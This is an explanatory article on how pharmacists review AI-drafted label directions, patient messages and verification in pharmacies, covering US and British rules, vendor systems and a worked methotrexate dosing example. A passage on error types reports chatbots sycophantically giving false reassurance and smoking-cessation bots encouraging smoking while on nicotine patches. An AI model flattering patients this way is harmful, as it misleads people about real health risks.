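# Pharmacist Review of AI-Generated Patient Communications and Medication Verification

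## How a prescription is checked and where AI enters

Pharmacist review of AI output means that a licensed pharmacist checks what an AI system has produced, can change or reject it, and records the review before the output takes effect. The output might be a reply to a patient's question, the directions on a medicine label, a warning about a drug interaction, or a match between a photograph of tablets and the drug on the prescription. Pharmacies checked human work at all of these points long before they used AI. In the United States, each state's board of pharmacy licenses and disciplines pharmacists and pharmacies and writes the practice rules that largely determine who may do which part of the work.

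Mistakes in this work are common, though few of them hurt anyone. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, a study of Amazon Pharmacy's own prescriptions, cite an estimate of 51.5 million dispensing errors a year in US community pharmacies, meaning the ordinary retail kind, and a pooled error rate of 1.5%. About 1% of medication errors lead to harm, by the figures they quote. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that produces text by predicting it from what came before.)

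### From the prescriber's order to the patient

Prescriptions increasingly reach a pharmacy electronically, though some still come by fax, by phone or on paper. A pharmacy technician, supervised by a pharmacist, usually then types the order into the pharmacy's computer, a step known as data entry. The technician turns the prescriber's shorthand into plain directions with up to five parts: a verb, a dose, a route into the body, a frequency, and any extra information, such as "for pain".

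Small errors in the directions can be dangerous. Pais and colleagues give the example of methotrexate capsules that a patient should take once weekly. If the technician types "once daily", the error can cause a collapse in the patient's blood cell counts, or death. Other directions are merely unclear. A patient given the direction "500 mg before procedure" has to work out how many tablets to take.

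A pharmacist then compares the typed prescription with the original and considers it against what the pharmacy knows of the patient. Part of this is drug utilization review (DUR), the check, before dispensing, that the drug and dose suit this particular patient. eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, a federal rule in the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out what DUR must cover for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It lists seven problems:

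- two drugs of the same class whose combined dose is risky or wasteful
- a drug that is wrong for someone with the patient's disease
- a harmful interaction between drugs
- an incorrect dose
- an incorrect length of treatment
- an allergy
- signs of abuse or misuse

The dose check rests on a simple sum. The rule defines daily dosage as

daily dosage = strength × quantity dispensed ÷ days' supply

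where days' supply is the number of days the medicine should last. Take the methotrexate order again, and suppose it is for four 20 mg capsules to last 28 days. The sum is 20 × 4 ÷ 28, or about 2.9 mg a day. Now suppose the technician types "daily" in the directions but leaves the days' supply at 28. The sum comes out the same, and a screen that relied on it alone would pass a label telling the patient to take 20 mg every day. So the pharmacist has to read the directions as well as the alerts.

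Software usually makes the first pass and raises those alerts, but the pharmacist decides what to do about them. The *Model State Pharmacy Act and Model Rules* (2026) is template legislation that the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) offers to the states. It lets technicians do a good deal under supervision but excludes them from DUR, "clinical conflict resolution" (roughly, settling the problems that DUR finds) and counselling. DUR also depends on the patient's profile, so neither the software nor the pharmacist will catch a penicillin allergy that nobody recorded.

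A technician or machine then fills the prescription by picking the drug from stock, counting it and putting it in a labelled container. Even if the prescription was typed correctly, the bottle can be wrong because someone took the wrong strength off the shelf, miscounted, or put one patient's label on another patient's medicine. Product verification checks that the drug, strength, quantity and label match the prescription.

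A pharmacist does not always do that check personally. Rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature require the final check before dispensing to confirm that the label is correct, the product is correct, and DUR is complete. A product verification technician or automated technology may do the label and product parts, but the rules offer no such alternative for DUR. The prescription record must identify the pharmacist responsible for each part, or the technician who did the check instead. A sign-off is the recorded release of a message, prescription or product by an identified pharmacist.

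At Amazon Pharmacy, "pharmacist verification" means checking the typed prescription, including for interactions with the patient's other drugs, before anyone fills the bottle. Despite the similar name, product verification is a separate check of the filled container.

When the medicine is ready, a pharmacist must offer or give patient counselling, which explains the medicine's use and risks. The federal Medicaid rule lists what counselling should cover where the pharmacist thinks it significant: what the medicine is, how to take it, precautions, common serious side effects, how patients can monitor themselves, storage, refills, and what to do after a missed dose. Patients may decline. States can decide whether other staff may make the offer, but the pharmacist must do the counselling. The obvious failure is that counselling never happens because the patient is in a hurry or sends a relative.

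The pharmacy then sends follow-up messages, such as refill reminders, delivery notices, and answers to questions that patients send through an app. Many are clerical, and any member of staff can send them, but some that look clerical are clinical. For example, a patient who writes "I forgot yesterday's tablet, should I take two today?" is asking about missed doses, which are on the federal list of counselling topics.

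### Reviewing, supervising and auditing

People use "pharmacist oversight" for several quite different arrangements, and for AI it matters a great deal which one a pharmacy has.

Review before release means that a pharmacist reads each output before it reaches the patient. A pharmacist who supervises a system is responsible for how it runs, sets limits on it and takes over when a case needs a person, but most outputs go out without anyone reading them first. Auditing happens afterwards, when someone goes back through records or reported errors to find what went wrong.

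Amazon Pharmacy has both review and something close to audit. Pharmacists check each typed prescription, and Pais and colleagues also describe a patient safety team of pharmacists and specially trained technicians who identify and analyse medication errors. Medicaid similarly pairs the check before dispensing with a retrospective review. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), this review covers several of the same problems, such as duplicated drugs and interactions, in prescriptions already dispensed.

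Review can catch an error before it reaches the patient; an error caught this way is called a near miss. An audit may find the same error a month later, which is too late to protect that patient, though finding it could help later ones.

*Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice* (2026), an interview study with 24 pharmacists in Ontario, Canada, uses "human in the loop" for systems in which a person must approve what the AI recommends, and "human out of the loop" for systems that act without approval, such as software that reorders stock when it runs low. It uses "human on the loop", which often means supervision in other fields, for a pharmacist who still has to approve each output but has stopped thinking about it. The researchers add that any in-the-loop system can end up this way, depending on how the pharmacist behaves.

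*The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) connects less careful checking to alert fatigue, the numbness that sets in when software raises too many warnings. This fatigue makes people more likely to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. A sign-off record could look the same whether or not the pharmacist checked carefully.

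### When the pharmacist is somewhere else

In telepharmacy, a pharmacist works away from both the patient and the place where the drug is dispensed. Telepharmacy takes several forms, and the pharmacist sees different things in each.

In remote order processing, a pharmacist or technician working at another site, sometimes at home, reviews and enters prescriptions on a screen. The remote pharmacist can do drug utilization review (DUR) about as well as one on the premises, provided they can see the patient's full profile. Somebody else has to check the bottle because the remote staff never handle the drug.

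A remote dispensing site is a physical outlet where technicians prepare and hand over medicines while a pharmacist elsewhere supervises and can counsel patients, usually by video. Colorado used to require such outlets to be more than 20 miles from the nearest pharmacy or other telepharmacy outlet. It dropped that limit in 2022, according to a 2026 NABP overview, and now allows them in areas of need, with a pharmacist manager supervising remotely. NABP's model rules advise states against mileage limits, partly because some city neighbourhoods have no pharmacy either. Under the model wording in NABP's *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation* (2017), telepharmacy takes place both where the patient is and where the pharmacist is, so a pharmacist who supervises across a state line answers to more than one board.

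Image-based checking lets a pharmacist at another pharmacy verify the product. A technician photographs the stock bottle, the tablets and the finished label, and the pharmacist compares the pictures with the prescription. The pharmacist can zoom in on the code stamped on a tablet, but cannot see what is under the top layer of tablets in the bottle unless the technician has photographed that too.

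Mail-order and online pharmacies are the form most patients will recognise. Pharmacists there work in a central facility or remotely, the medicine arrives by post or courier, and the patient may never speak to anyone. Federal Medicaid rules require these pharmacies to offer counselling over a toll-free phone line. When Amazon (2026) announced a full Spanish-language version of its pharmacy in September, it promised home delivery nationwide and access to a pharmacist at any hour. But patients have to call, and until they do, they get most of their information from the label and messages, so mistakes in these are more serious than they would be at a pharmacy counter.

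The categories overlap in practice. In October 2025 Amazon introduced kiosks at One Medical clinics that combine an online pharmacy with on-site stock. Each kiosk holds the medicines that the clinic's doctors tend to prescribe. The patient pays in the app, an Amazon pharmacist reviews the medication, and the patient scans a code to collect it within minutes.

### Where the AI tools sit

Pharmacies now use AI at nearly every step. NABP lists interaction and allergy screening, data entry, "smart verification", chatbots, phone assistants and refill reminders among current uses. Research on the dangers has lagged behind this use. Zhang and colleagues found 272 papers and reports that mentioned some risk to patients from pharmacy AI, but only 18 devoted at least half their length to the subject.

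At data entry, AI is mainly used to write label directions from the prescriber's text. CVS Health (2026), which has about 9,000 retail pharmacies, announced in June that *Newsweek* had given an award to its system for interpreting prescriptions and standardising instructions. According to Chain Store Age's *CVS Health embeds AI into pharmacy dispensing*, the company trained open-source LLMs to interpret complex directions that staff used to transcribe by hand, and other AI-driven logic calculates the days' supply from the frequency, quantity and duration on the prescription. The dose calculation in DUR uses this days' supply, so an error in it could distort the safety check that comes next.

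The article reports faster filling but gives no figures for speed or accuracy, and it does not describe how pharmacists check the directions. That check matters because technicians who transcribed prescriptions by hand made some mistakes, but they did read the prescriber's words. Where software replaces the technician, the pharmacist may be the first person to read them.

Amazon Pharmacy kept the technician in the process when it tested its own system, MEDIC. The software suggests directions, the technician accepts or edits them, and a pharmacist checks the result. MEDIC also compares what the technician types with the prescriber's text and flags clinical differences. Pais and colleagues report that near misses involving directions fell by 33% during the test compared with Amazon's previous system. The drop probably reflects fewer errors, but an error counts as a near miss only if a pharmacist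 notices it. Some of the drop could therefore come from pharmacists reading tidy, machine-written directions less closely, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Amazon states that a pharmacist still reviews every prescription.

In DUR, pharmacy software has long screened for interactions and doses, and researchers are now trying LLMs on the same task. One reason is pharmacists' growing workload. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a study from China, describes pharmacists who must judge more prescriptions, for more drugs, in limited time. Results so far suggest a supporting role for LLMs. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* compared five general-purpose models on questions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The models did well at spotting wrong dosage forms and routes but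 missed a lot in children's medicine and cancer care. The researchers consider them fit only for preliminary screening.

At product verification, image recognition compares a picture of the tablets with reference images of the expected drug. Pharmacists also use image recognition informally. Many pharmacists in *Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice* had used Google Lens, a general image-search app, to identify an unfamiliar medicine, for instance when a visitor from abroad wanted something similar to a product from home. They did this on their own phones, and most had little idea what part AI played in the app. These identifications are presumably not in the pharmacy's records unless the pharmacist writes them down.

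Practice varies most for patient messages. Review before release suits drafted replies because a person has to press send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, with live pilots mainly in the inboxes of hospital record systems. Few clinicians in those pilots used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. The person who reviews AI output need not be a pharmacist. At Amazon Pharmacy, according to an AWS case study, customer care representatives review a model's summaries of help-centre material.

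Amazon's patient chatbot works differently. An Amazon engineer writes in AWS's *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI* that pharmacists "oversee these interactions" and are available for escalations. He also mentions that in-house pharmacists verified the AI's responses, but he is describing how the company tested and developed the system, not a pharmacist's review of each reply before a patient reads it.

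Lumistry (2026), a vendor, announced a voice agent in April to replace pharmacies' phone menus with conversation and cut the number of routine calls that staff handle. A pharmacist has almost no way to check a voice agent's answers in advance, because the caller hears each one as the software produces it. The pharmacist can restrict the topics, take over a call or listen to recordings later.

Pharmacists at a national chain would have little chance of reading every automated reminder, even if the system held them for review. Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026) describes an "always on" agent in CVS's new Health100 platform that could remind a patient with diabetes to refill insulin before a trip. If the doctor changed the insulin last week and the record has not been updated, the reminder may be for the wrong insulin.

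## Which laws, rules and contracts require the review

The duty to have a pharmacist review AI output comes mostly from older laws and rules, in which legislatures and boards of pharmacy reserved certain tasks for pharmacists decades ago. A pharmacy that uses software for one of those tasks still needs a pharmacist to carry it out. Newer AI laws, AI companies' terms of use and professional standards add requirements, though several of the new laws don't cover ordinary pharmacies. No country or US state appears to have a rule that names AI and requires a pharmacist to review each output before it reaches a patient.

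### Rules that mention AI

Great Britain comes closest to requiring the review. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) regulates pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacies there. In its *Position statement* (2026), the GPhC expects those who use AI to understand a tool's limits, be trained to use it, tell patients how AI is used in their care, and "review outputs from AI tools for accuracy, bias or misleading information."

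That wording does not specify whether the review has to come before release, or whether every output needs one. It covers technicians as well as pharmacists, so it does not reserve the review for a pharmacist. It is an expectation under the GPhC's general standards, not a separate rule, but the GPhC can investigate a pharmacist who fails to use proper judgement with an AI tool. Pharmacy owners must also be able to show inspectors that they checked a tool was safe before using it, trained their staff and kept monitoring the tool.

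Few American pharmacy boards named AI as a key concern when NABP surveyed them in August 2025. Of the 30 that replied, six (20%) named AI, compared with 18 (60%) that named remote product verification, 15 (50%) that named pharmacists practising from home and nine (30%) that named drone delivery. Only three boards asked for research and model regulations on AI.

The ranking probably understates how much AI the boards deal with, because a remote verification system or a kiosk may well use AI. The survey is also more than a year old. Twenty-one of the 30 boards said that companies or others had approached them about technology or ways of working that current rules might not cover. NABP's committee heard of one jurisdiction that was testing an AI scribe, which writes up conversations with patients. The board there found no rule against it, but had concerns and wrote an AI policy only for that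 use.

### How older pharmacy law creates the duty

The federal Medicaid rules on DUR and counselling date from the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 (OBRA 90), which required states to set up DUR programmes as a condition of federal funding for Medicaid patients' outpatient drugs. Each programme had to include a review before every prescription was filled, and states had to set standards for counselling by pharmacists. These requirements cover only Medicaid patients, but most states later applied similar counselling rules to all patients.

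The federal rule reserves counselling for the pharmacist. For drug utilization review (DUR), it mainly requires that the review take place, and state law usually determines who performs it. Wisconsin's rules, for example, reserve DUR for pharmacists.

States also define the practice of pharmacy and restrict it to people with a licence. NABP's *Model Pharmacist Practice Act* (2026), an optional template issued in August, includes interpreting and evaluating prescriptions, dispensing, and patient counselling in its definition. It includes "final verification" in dispensing and lists DUR among pharmacist care services.

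If state law requires a pharmacist to perform drug utilization review (DUR), an LLM screen that finds no interactions does not complete the review, because the model has no licence. The pharmacist can use the result as evidence, as pharmacists have used software alerts for years, but still has to reach a conclusion about the prescription.

It is much less clear how much work has to go into that conclusion. Rules of this kind identify who must do the task and often require a record of it, but they rarely specify how to do it. A pharmacist who reads the model's conclusion, agrees and signs may well have complied with the rule as written. Strictly, the duty is to review the prescription, and the pharmacist reviews the AI's output only because it has become part of that job.

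Older law therefore does not require review of tasks that it never reserved for licence holders. Software can type prescriptions or send delivery notices without breaking licensing rules. A pharmacist does have to review AI-written label directions, because they appear in the typed prescription and on the label, and the pharmacist must later check both.

Chatbots fall somewhere in between. If a chatbot advises a patient on a missed dose, which is a counselling topic, the pharmacy could argue that the advice is general information and that a pharmacist is available for counselling. But in March 2026 an NABP committee recommended changing "patient counseling" to "patient counseling and education" in the model definition of pharmacy practice. A state that adopts the wider phrase could more easily treat the chatbot's answer as unlicensed practice, though it is unclear whether a board would do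 so.

The August model act would also stop boards from requiring advance permission for new technology that the law does not otherwise prohibit, provided the pharmacy meets the standard of care, which is the care a prudent pharmacist with similar training would take. A pharmacist could delegate any task to "any individual" who is supervised and has the education, training and experience to do it safely. In ordinary legal usage an individual is a human being, so a pharmacist could delegate to a technician but probably not to an AI system. Boards could also waive rules in the public interest, and Utah has already allowed a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions.

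### California's disclosure law for AI messages

Newer laws deal with AI directly. The best known of those on patient messages is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025. It requires disclosure but not review, and it drops the disclosure requirement if a licensed person has reviewed the message.

The Act applies when a covered organisation uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about a patient's health. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat or video. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters are exempt.

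Under AB 3030, a message needs neither the disclaimer nor the instructions if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed it. For example, suppose a clinic's software drafts a note telling a patient that her potassium is slightly high and that she should stop using salt substitutes. The clinic can send the note unread with the disclaimer and instructions, or have such a provider review it and send it without them.

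The Act does not define "read and reviewed" or set a minimum standard for the review. Chambers (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes a duty to document the review and any changes, but the Act contains no such duty. A clinic would still be wise to keep a record, since it might have to prove that the exemption applied.

Under the exemption, if a clinician approves a message after barely glancing at it, the patient gets neither a proper check nor a warning that AI wrote it. She would have received the warning if nobody had reviewed the message.

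AB 3030 does not appear to cover ordinary pharmacies. It applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practice offices. In *California AB 3030*, Wrigley (2024) traces "health facility" to section 1250 of the state's Health and Safety Code, which deals with hospitals, nursing homes and other places that admit patients for a day or more. A retail or mail-order pharmacy is none of these. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Legislation and Regulation Committee Report* (2026) supports this reading, because the board concluded that a later bill listing the same organisations did not apply to pharmacies.

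The same message can fall under different rules depending on who sends it. For example, AB 3030 probably applies if a One Medical clinic in California uses AI to write to a patient about a new medicine, but probably does not apply if Amazon Pharmacy sends the same message about the medicine it dispensed from a kiosk in that clinic.

Pharmacists in hospitals and clinics can act as the reviewer because the Act defines a health care provider as anyone licensed or certified under a division of state law that includes pharmacy. California licenses pharmacy technicians under the same division, so on its face the definition seems to let a technician's review remove the need for the disclaimer too. Pharmacy law would still limit what the technician could tell the patient.

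### California's 2026 law on clinical decisions

California has passed a second law, AB 1979, on clinical decisions. The governor approved it on 30 September 2026, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). Most California laws take effect the following January, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

An earlier version came much closer to requiring review. California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes the April text, which prohibited clinical decisions based solely on a decision-support system's output. A licensed professional had to exercise independent judgement "when reviewing and approving" any decision based on that output.

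CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) records how amendments softened this requirement in stages. The professional no longer had to exercise judgement, only to retain "the ability to exercise" it. The organisation had to take reasonable steps to ensure this, instead of having to ensure it. Finally, the amendments removed the words about reviewing and approving.

The April text would have required a hospital pharmacist to review a decision based on an AI dose recommendation. The final text requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to keep the pharmacist free to disagree with the recommendation, but this part of the law does not require the pharmacist to look at it.

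A stricter part of the law bars a covered organisation from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. If state law requires a pharmacist to do DUR, a hospital cannot let AI do it alone. This makes the older rules more important, because they determine which functions AI may not perform independently. Reminders, record updates and help with finding information are exempt where they involve no professional judgement.

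AB 1979 leaves out the same pharmacies as AB 3030. The board of pharmacy offered to support the bill if the legislature extended it to every place where pharmacists practise, but the final text still covers only the original four kinds of organisation. Community pharmacists in California must still follow pharmacy law, but neither Act gives their employers a specific duty about AI.

### Other state laws on AI in health care

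A few states do require clinicians to review AI output, though in other kinds of care. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they review the records it creates. A 2025 Illinois law on psychotherapy requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. California's SB 1120, which Chambers also covers, lets health insurers use AI when deciding whether care is medically necessary, but a physician or another qualified professional has to make the decision. The law can affect a pharmacy's patients when an insurer refuses to pay for a drug, but it puts no duty on the pharmacist.

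The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Recent legislation* lists AB 489, which prohibits AI from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is giving the advice. A pharmacy chatbot therefore cannot introduce itself as "your pharmacist". The pharmacy can meet that rule by changing the chatbot's name, without having a pharmacist review its messages.

### What AI companies require of their customers

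A pharmacy may also have a contractual duty to arrange a review. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treats health care decisions and medical guidance as high-risk uses. A customer who uses Anthropic's models for advice that directly affects people in these areas must have a qualified professional review the content before it goes out, and must disclose that AI was involved. These requirements cover output that consumers see, and Anthropic has said they do not extend to dealings between businesses.

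OpenAI's looser policy of October 2025 forbids using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The wording does not make clear whether a pharmacist must read every message or whether it is enough for a pharmacist to design the system and take over difficult cases.

Both policies bind whoever agreed to them, which may be the pharmacy or a software vendor that builds on the model and sells to pharmacies. If it is the vendor, the pharmacy's duties depend on the vendor's contract with the pharmacy. The individual pharmacist usually has no agreement with the AI company. The AI company can cut off access if a customer breaks the terms, but a board of pharmacy does not enforce them, and a patient would probably struggle to. Both companies revise their policies occasionally, so a pharmacy has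 to check the version in force.

These terms also leave out a lot of pharmacy AI. A pharmacy can run an open-source model like CVS's on its own computers without an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, so their policies don't apply. For the same reason, they don't apply to older screening software or pill recognition.

### What professional bodies recommend

Professional bodies agree that pharmacists should stay in charge of AI, but their emphasis differs. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), whose members work mainly in hospitals and health systems, is most concerned with who chooses and tests the tools. HCN's *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy* summarises the society's 2025 statement as saying that pharmacists should lead the design, validation and governance of AI. The summary adds that only 37% of health systems say they are ready to validate AI tools.

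The International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP), which represents pharmacists' organisations worldwide, is more direct. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, adopted in August 2025, states that pharmacists "must always supervise and validate" any AI process related to health care. Even this does not call on pharmacists to read every output, since validating a process could mean testing it thoroughly and then checking samples.

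The Royal Pharmaceutical Society, now the Royal College of Pharmacy, supports AI that takes over routine tasks and gives staff more time for patients. P3pharmacy's *RPS launches new policy on use of ‘AI in Pharmacy’* quotes the society as saying that AI's larger effect will be augmenting human abilities, "not replacing them".

In August 2026, Britain's Pharmacists' Defence Association issued more specific guidance for individual pharmacists, advising them to find out where AI enters their workflow and to evaluate its output critically before acting on it (*PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026). None of these documents is law, but a board or court could treat them as evidence of what a careful pharmacist does, so a recommendation can gradually become part of the standard of care.

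### Why the reviewer needs a licence

One reason to require a licensed reviewer is that AI errors can be hard for an untrained reader to spot. FIP points out that AI systems can invent information, miss context and fail to verify their own answers. For example, an AI might draft a reply suggesting ibuprofen to a patient with a headache. Ibuprofen is a common headache treatment, but it raises the risk of serious bleeding if the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A clerk could approve the reply because it reads well, whereas a pharmacist should know to check what else the patient takes.

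Training matters less when anybody could see the error. Confirming that a label has the right patient's name takes attention but very little knowledge of pharmacology. Regulators already accept this to some extent, as Wisconsin's product-check rules show.

Another reason is that a second check catches some of the errors the first one missed. If software gets one set of directions in 500 wrong, and the pharmacist catches four out of five of those errors, then one set in 2,500 is still wrong after both checks. That figure assumes that whatever caused the software's error does not also mislead the pharmacist. If the software misreads a smudged fax and the pharmacist sees only the software's transcription, the pharmacist may catch far fewer than four in five.

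A technician or another program might do the second check instead of a pharmacist. The case for requiring a pharmacist's licence is therefore strongest where the check calls for clinical judgement about a particular patient, as DUR and counselling do.

The remaining reason is accountability. A board can suspend a pharmacist's licence, and a patient can sue the pharmacist. The GPhC holds pharmacists personally accountable even when they use AI, and expects them to be able to explain how they exercised their judgement. It has no such power over AI tools, which it does not regulate or assess for safety. A patient or a board can also pursue the company, but that happens months after the mistake, whereas the pharmacist can stop the medicine before it goes out.

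### Whether the rule protects a profession's territory

Critics of occupational licensing argue that such rules protect licence holders. This criticism has some merit in pharmacy, where pharmacists' own organisations wrote most of the statements that call for pharmacist oversight. *Pharmacists are critical to ensure safe, ethical integration of AI*, a Pharmacy Times opinion piece about ASHP's work, argues that AI in health care "will be lacking without our expertise". Four of the five members of the California board committee that reviewed AB 1979 are licensees. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill, and National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presents it partly as a defence of nurses' professional judgement.

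Other evidence suggests that these groups are not mainly protecting their own work. The California Medical Association opposed AB 1979, even though the bill would have helped reserve clinical work for doctors, among others. The California State Board of Pharmacy considers a total ban on AI neither necessary nor good for patients. It says AI may assist a pharmacist's clinical judgement but "cannot and should not supplant" it. NABP's model act would let pharmacists delegate more work and make new technology easier to introduce, which a profession would be unlikely to propose if its main aim were to keep others out.

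A rule that serves pharmacists' interests may still protect patients. Whether it does depends on how many harmful errors pharmacists catch that a cheaper check would miss. The objection seems fairly strong for tasks a machine can also do, like matching a barcode, but weaker for DUR, as long as current systems still miss problems that a pharmacist would recognise. If software became reliably better than pharmacists at DUR, their training would no longer be much of a reason to require a licence, and the argument for requiring one would rest mainly on accountability.

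### Whether the signer takes the blame for hidden errors

The other main objection is that review moves the blame from the company that built or bought the AI to the employee who signs. Suppose an AI summary of a patient's record omits her kidney disease, and the pharmacist approves a dose safe for most people but not for her. The sign-off record shows the pharmacist's name but may not show that the summary was incomplete.

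A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the pharmacist fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. If no reasonable pharmacist could have known about the kidney disease, the claim against the individual pharmacist should fail. But boards and courts decide what was visible after the harm has happened, when the error looks obvious. If the full record was one click away, they might conclude that the pharmacist should have opened it.

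Courts have had little chance to decide how AI changes legal responsibility. Pharmacy Times' *Carefully consider ethical implications of artificial intelligence use in pharmacy* notes that several parties may share responsibility and that there is no clear legal framework. FIP has asked governments to create one. Under NABP's model act, a board could discipline a pharmacist for departing substantially from the standard of care "regardless of whether actual injury to a patient is established". That wording could cover a pharmacist who approves AI output without reading it, even if every message turned out to be correct.

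Regulators have started to consider who besides the signer is responsible. In 2026 an NABP committee approved a decision tree to help boards decide whether the pharmacy's owner, its supervising pharmacist or both should answer for a breach of the rules. A similar tool from 2025 deals with individual pharmacists and technicians after an error. Both follow "just culture", which means examining the system people worked in before punishing anyone. AB 1979 likewise places its main duties on the organisation, and the GPhC expects owners to check and monitor the tools they buy.

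These measures make a fairer outcome more likely, but a board can use a decision tree well only if it knows what the pharmacist saw at the time. A pharmacy could help by saving the AI's output and the source material along with the signature. If the screen showed the prescriber's original words beside the AI's directions, the board can reasonably ask why the pharmacist missed a difference between them. If it showed only the AI's version, the pharmacist had nothing to compare it with, and it is more useful to ask why the owner bought a system that worked that way.

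## Checking messages and directions written for patients

To check whether an AI's draft is correct, a pharmacist needs to see the information the AI worked from, plus some sources it may not have had. With the draft alone, the pharmacist can judge only whether it reads well.

The AI usually writes label directions from the prescriber's text and a drug code. When it drafts a reply to a patient, it may have the patient's question, a medication list, recent orders and some help articles or drug leaflets. The pharmacist should be able to open all of these, because a draft can match its source and still be wrong if the source was out of date.

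The pharmacist then compares the draft with the prescriber's original prescription, which gives the intended drug, dose, frequency and duration. The patient's record shows allergies, illnesses, other medicines and what the patient took last time. A drug reference gives the normal doses, warnings and storage rules.

The pharmacist sends the message if everything agrees, and edits it if the fault is small and contained. A draft that answers the wrong question or discusses the wrong drug is usually quicker to reject and rewrite. Sometimes the pharmacist has to telephone the patient. If a patient writes that she "felt funny" after her new blood pressure tablet, the pharmacist can't tell from the record what she meant.

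### Kinds of error

The errors fall into seven classes. Pais and colleagues saw a general-purpose LLM make the insulin error below in a test. The other examples are invented.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or frequency | Directions include a bedtime dose of insulin that the doctor never ordered | The prescription |
| Invented fact | A message tells the patient to keep metformin tablets in the fridge | A drug reference |
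| Omitted warning | A message explains how to take alendronate, a bone medicine, but not that the patient must stay upright for half an hour afterwards | A drug reference |
| False reassurance | A patient taking lisinopril for blood pressure reports swollen lips, and the draft calls this a mild side effect | Clinical knowledge |
| Outdated medication list | A draft approves St John's wort, a herbal remedy, because the list lacks an antidepressant that another clinic started last week | The patient, or a newer record |
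| Wording the patient cannot follow | "Administer one tablet sublingually", for a tablet that dissolves under the tongue | Reading it as the patient would |
| Mistranslation | Spanish directions keep the English word "once", which is Spanish for "eleven" | Someone who reads both languages |

Unclear wording is the only one of these that a careful reader can reliably spot from the draft alone. Omitted warnings are probably the hardest to notice, because every sentence in the draft may be true and the pharmacist has to know what should be there. Adding every possible warning would not solve this, because few patients would read a message as long as a drug leaflet.

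False reassurance is a particular risk with chatbots because they tend to agree with the person they are talking to (sycophancy). A patient who writes "it's probably nothing, right?" invites the chatbot to agree. *Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice* mentions reports of chatbots for people giving up smoking that encouraged them to smoke while wearing nicotine patches. In the lisinopril example, the pharmacist should telephone the patient and direct her to emergency care, as well as correct the draft, because swollen lips can be the start of a reaction that closes the airway.

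An outdated medication list can mislead the reviewer as easily as the AI. The California State Board of Pharmacy warns in its *Communication and Public Education Committee Report* (2026) that the AI tools patients use typically lack their full medical history, allergies and laboratory results. A pharmacy's own system may hold more of this information, but if the pharmacist checks the draft against the same incomplete list the AI used, the check will not reveal the missing medications. The pharmacist may have to ask the patient what else they take.

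A pharmacist who doesn't read Spanish cannot check Spanish directions. Translating them back into English by machine is a weak substitute, because a program that left "once" in place the first time might well return it unchanged. California requires pharmacies to have procedures for identifying a patient's language and providing interpretation at no charge to the patient. The Ontario researchers report that some health workers instead use translation programs on their own phones. The need for bilingual checking grows as pharmacies translate more of their material. *Amazon Pharmacy Expands End-to-End Spanish-Language Platform for 45M Americans* (Pennic, 2026) describes a service that runs from medication descriptions to the printed packaging.

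### A weekly prescription with a daily message

The earlier methotrexate prescription was for one 20 mg capsule by mouth once weekly, with four capsules to last 28 days. Suppose the pharmacy's AI drafts this message: "Your methotrexate is ready. Take one 20 mg capsule by mouth once daily. Swallow it with water."

The message passes a language check because its spelling and grammar are correct, its sentences are short, and most patients could follow the instruction. It also names the right drug and strength, and "once daily" is such a common direction that it doesn't look odd.

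Automatic scoring can miss the error too. BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, scores a text from 0 to 1 by comparing runs of one to four words with a reference text. Compare "take 20 mg by mouth once daily" with the correct "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly". Six of the seven single words match, as do five of the six pairs, four of the five triples and three of the four runs of four words. The two texts are the same length, so BLEU is the geometric mean of those fractions:

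BLEU = (6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) = (3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.81

Pais and colleagues note that people often treat a score above 0.7 as close to human performance on some tasks, but warn that a direction can score well even if it has "every 12 hours" instead of "every 4 hours".

LLMs have a similar weakness. Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers on the Amazon study, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that training barely penalises a model for changing "weekly" to "daily", because nearly all of the other words are right. The training process doesn't give extra weight to that error, even though it could kill someone.

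Checking the directions means comparing each part with the prescription. Here the verb, dose and route agree, but the frequency does not. The quantity is another clue, because four capsules taken one a day would run out in four days, and the prescription is meant to last 28. In those four days the patient would have taken 80 mg, the amount intended for four weeks.

Checking a message works only if the pharmacist compares it with the prescriber's original words. If a technician mistakenly typed "daily" and the AI drafted the message from that record, the message will match the record even though both are wrong, and the label is probably wrong too.

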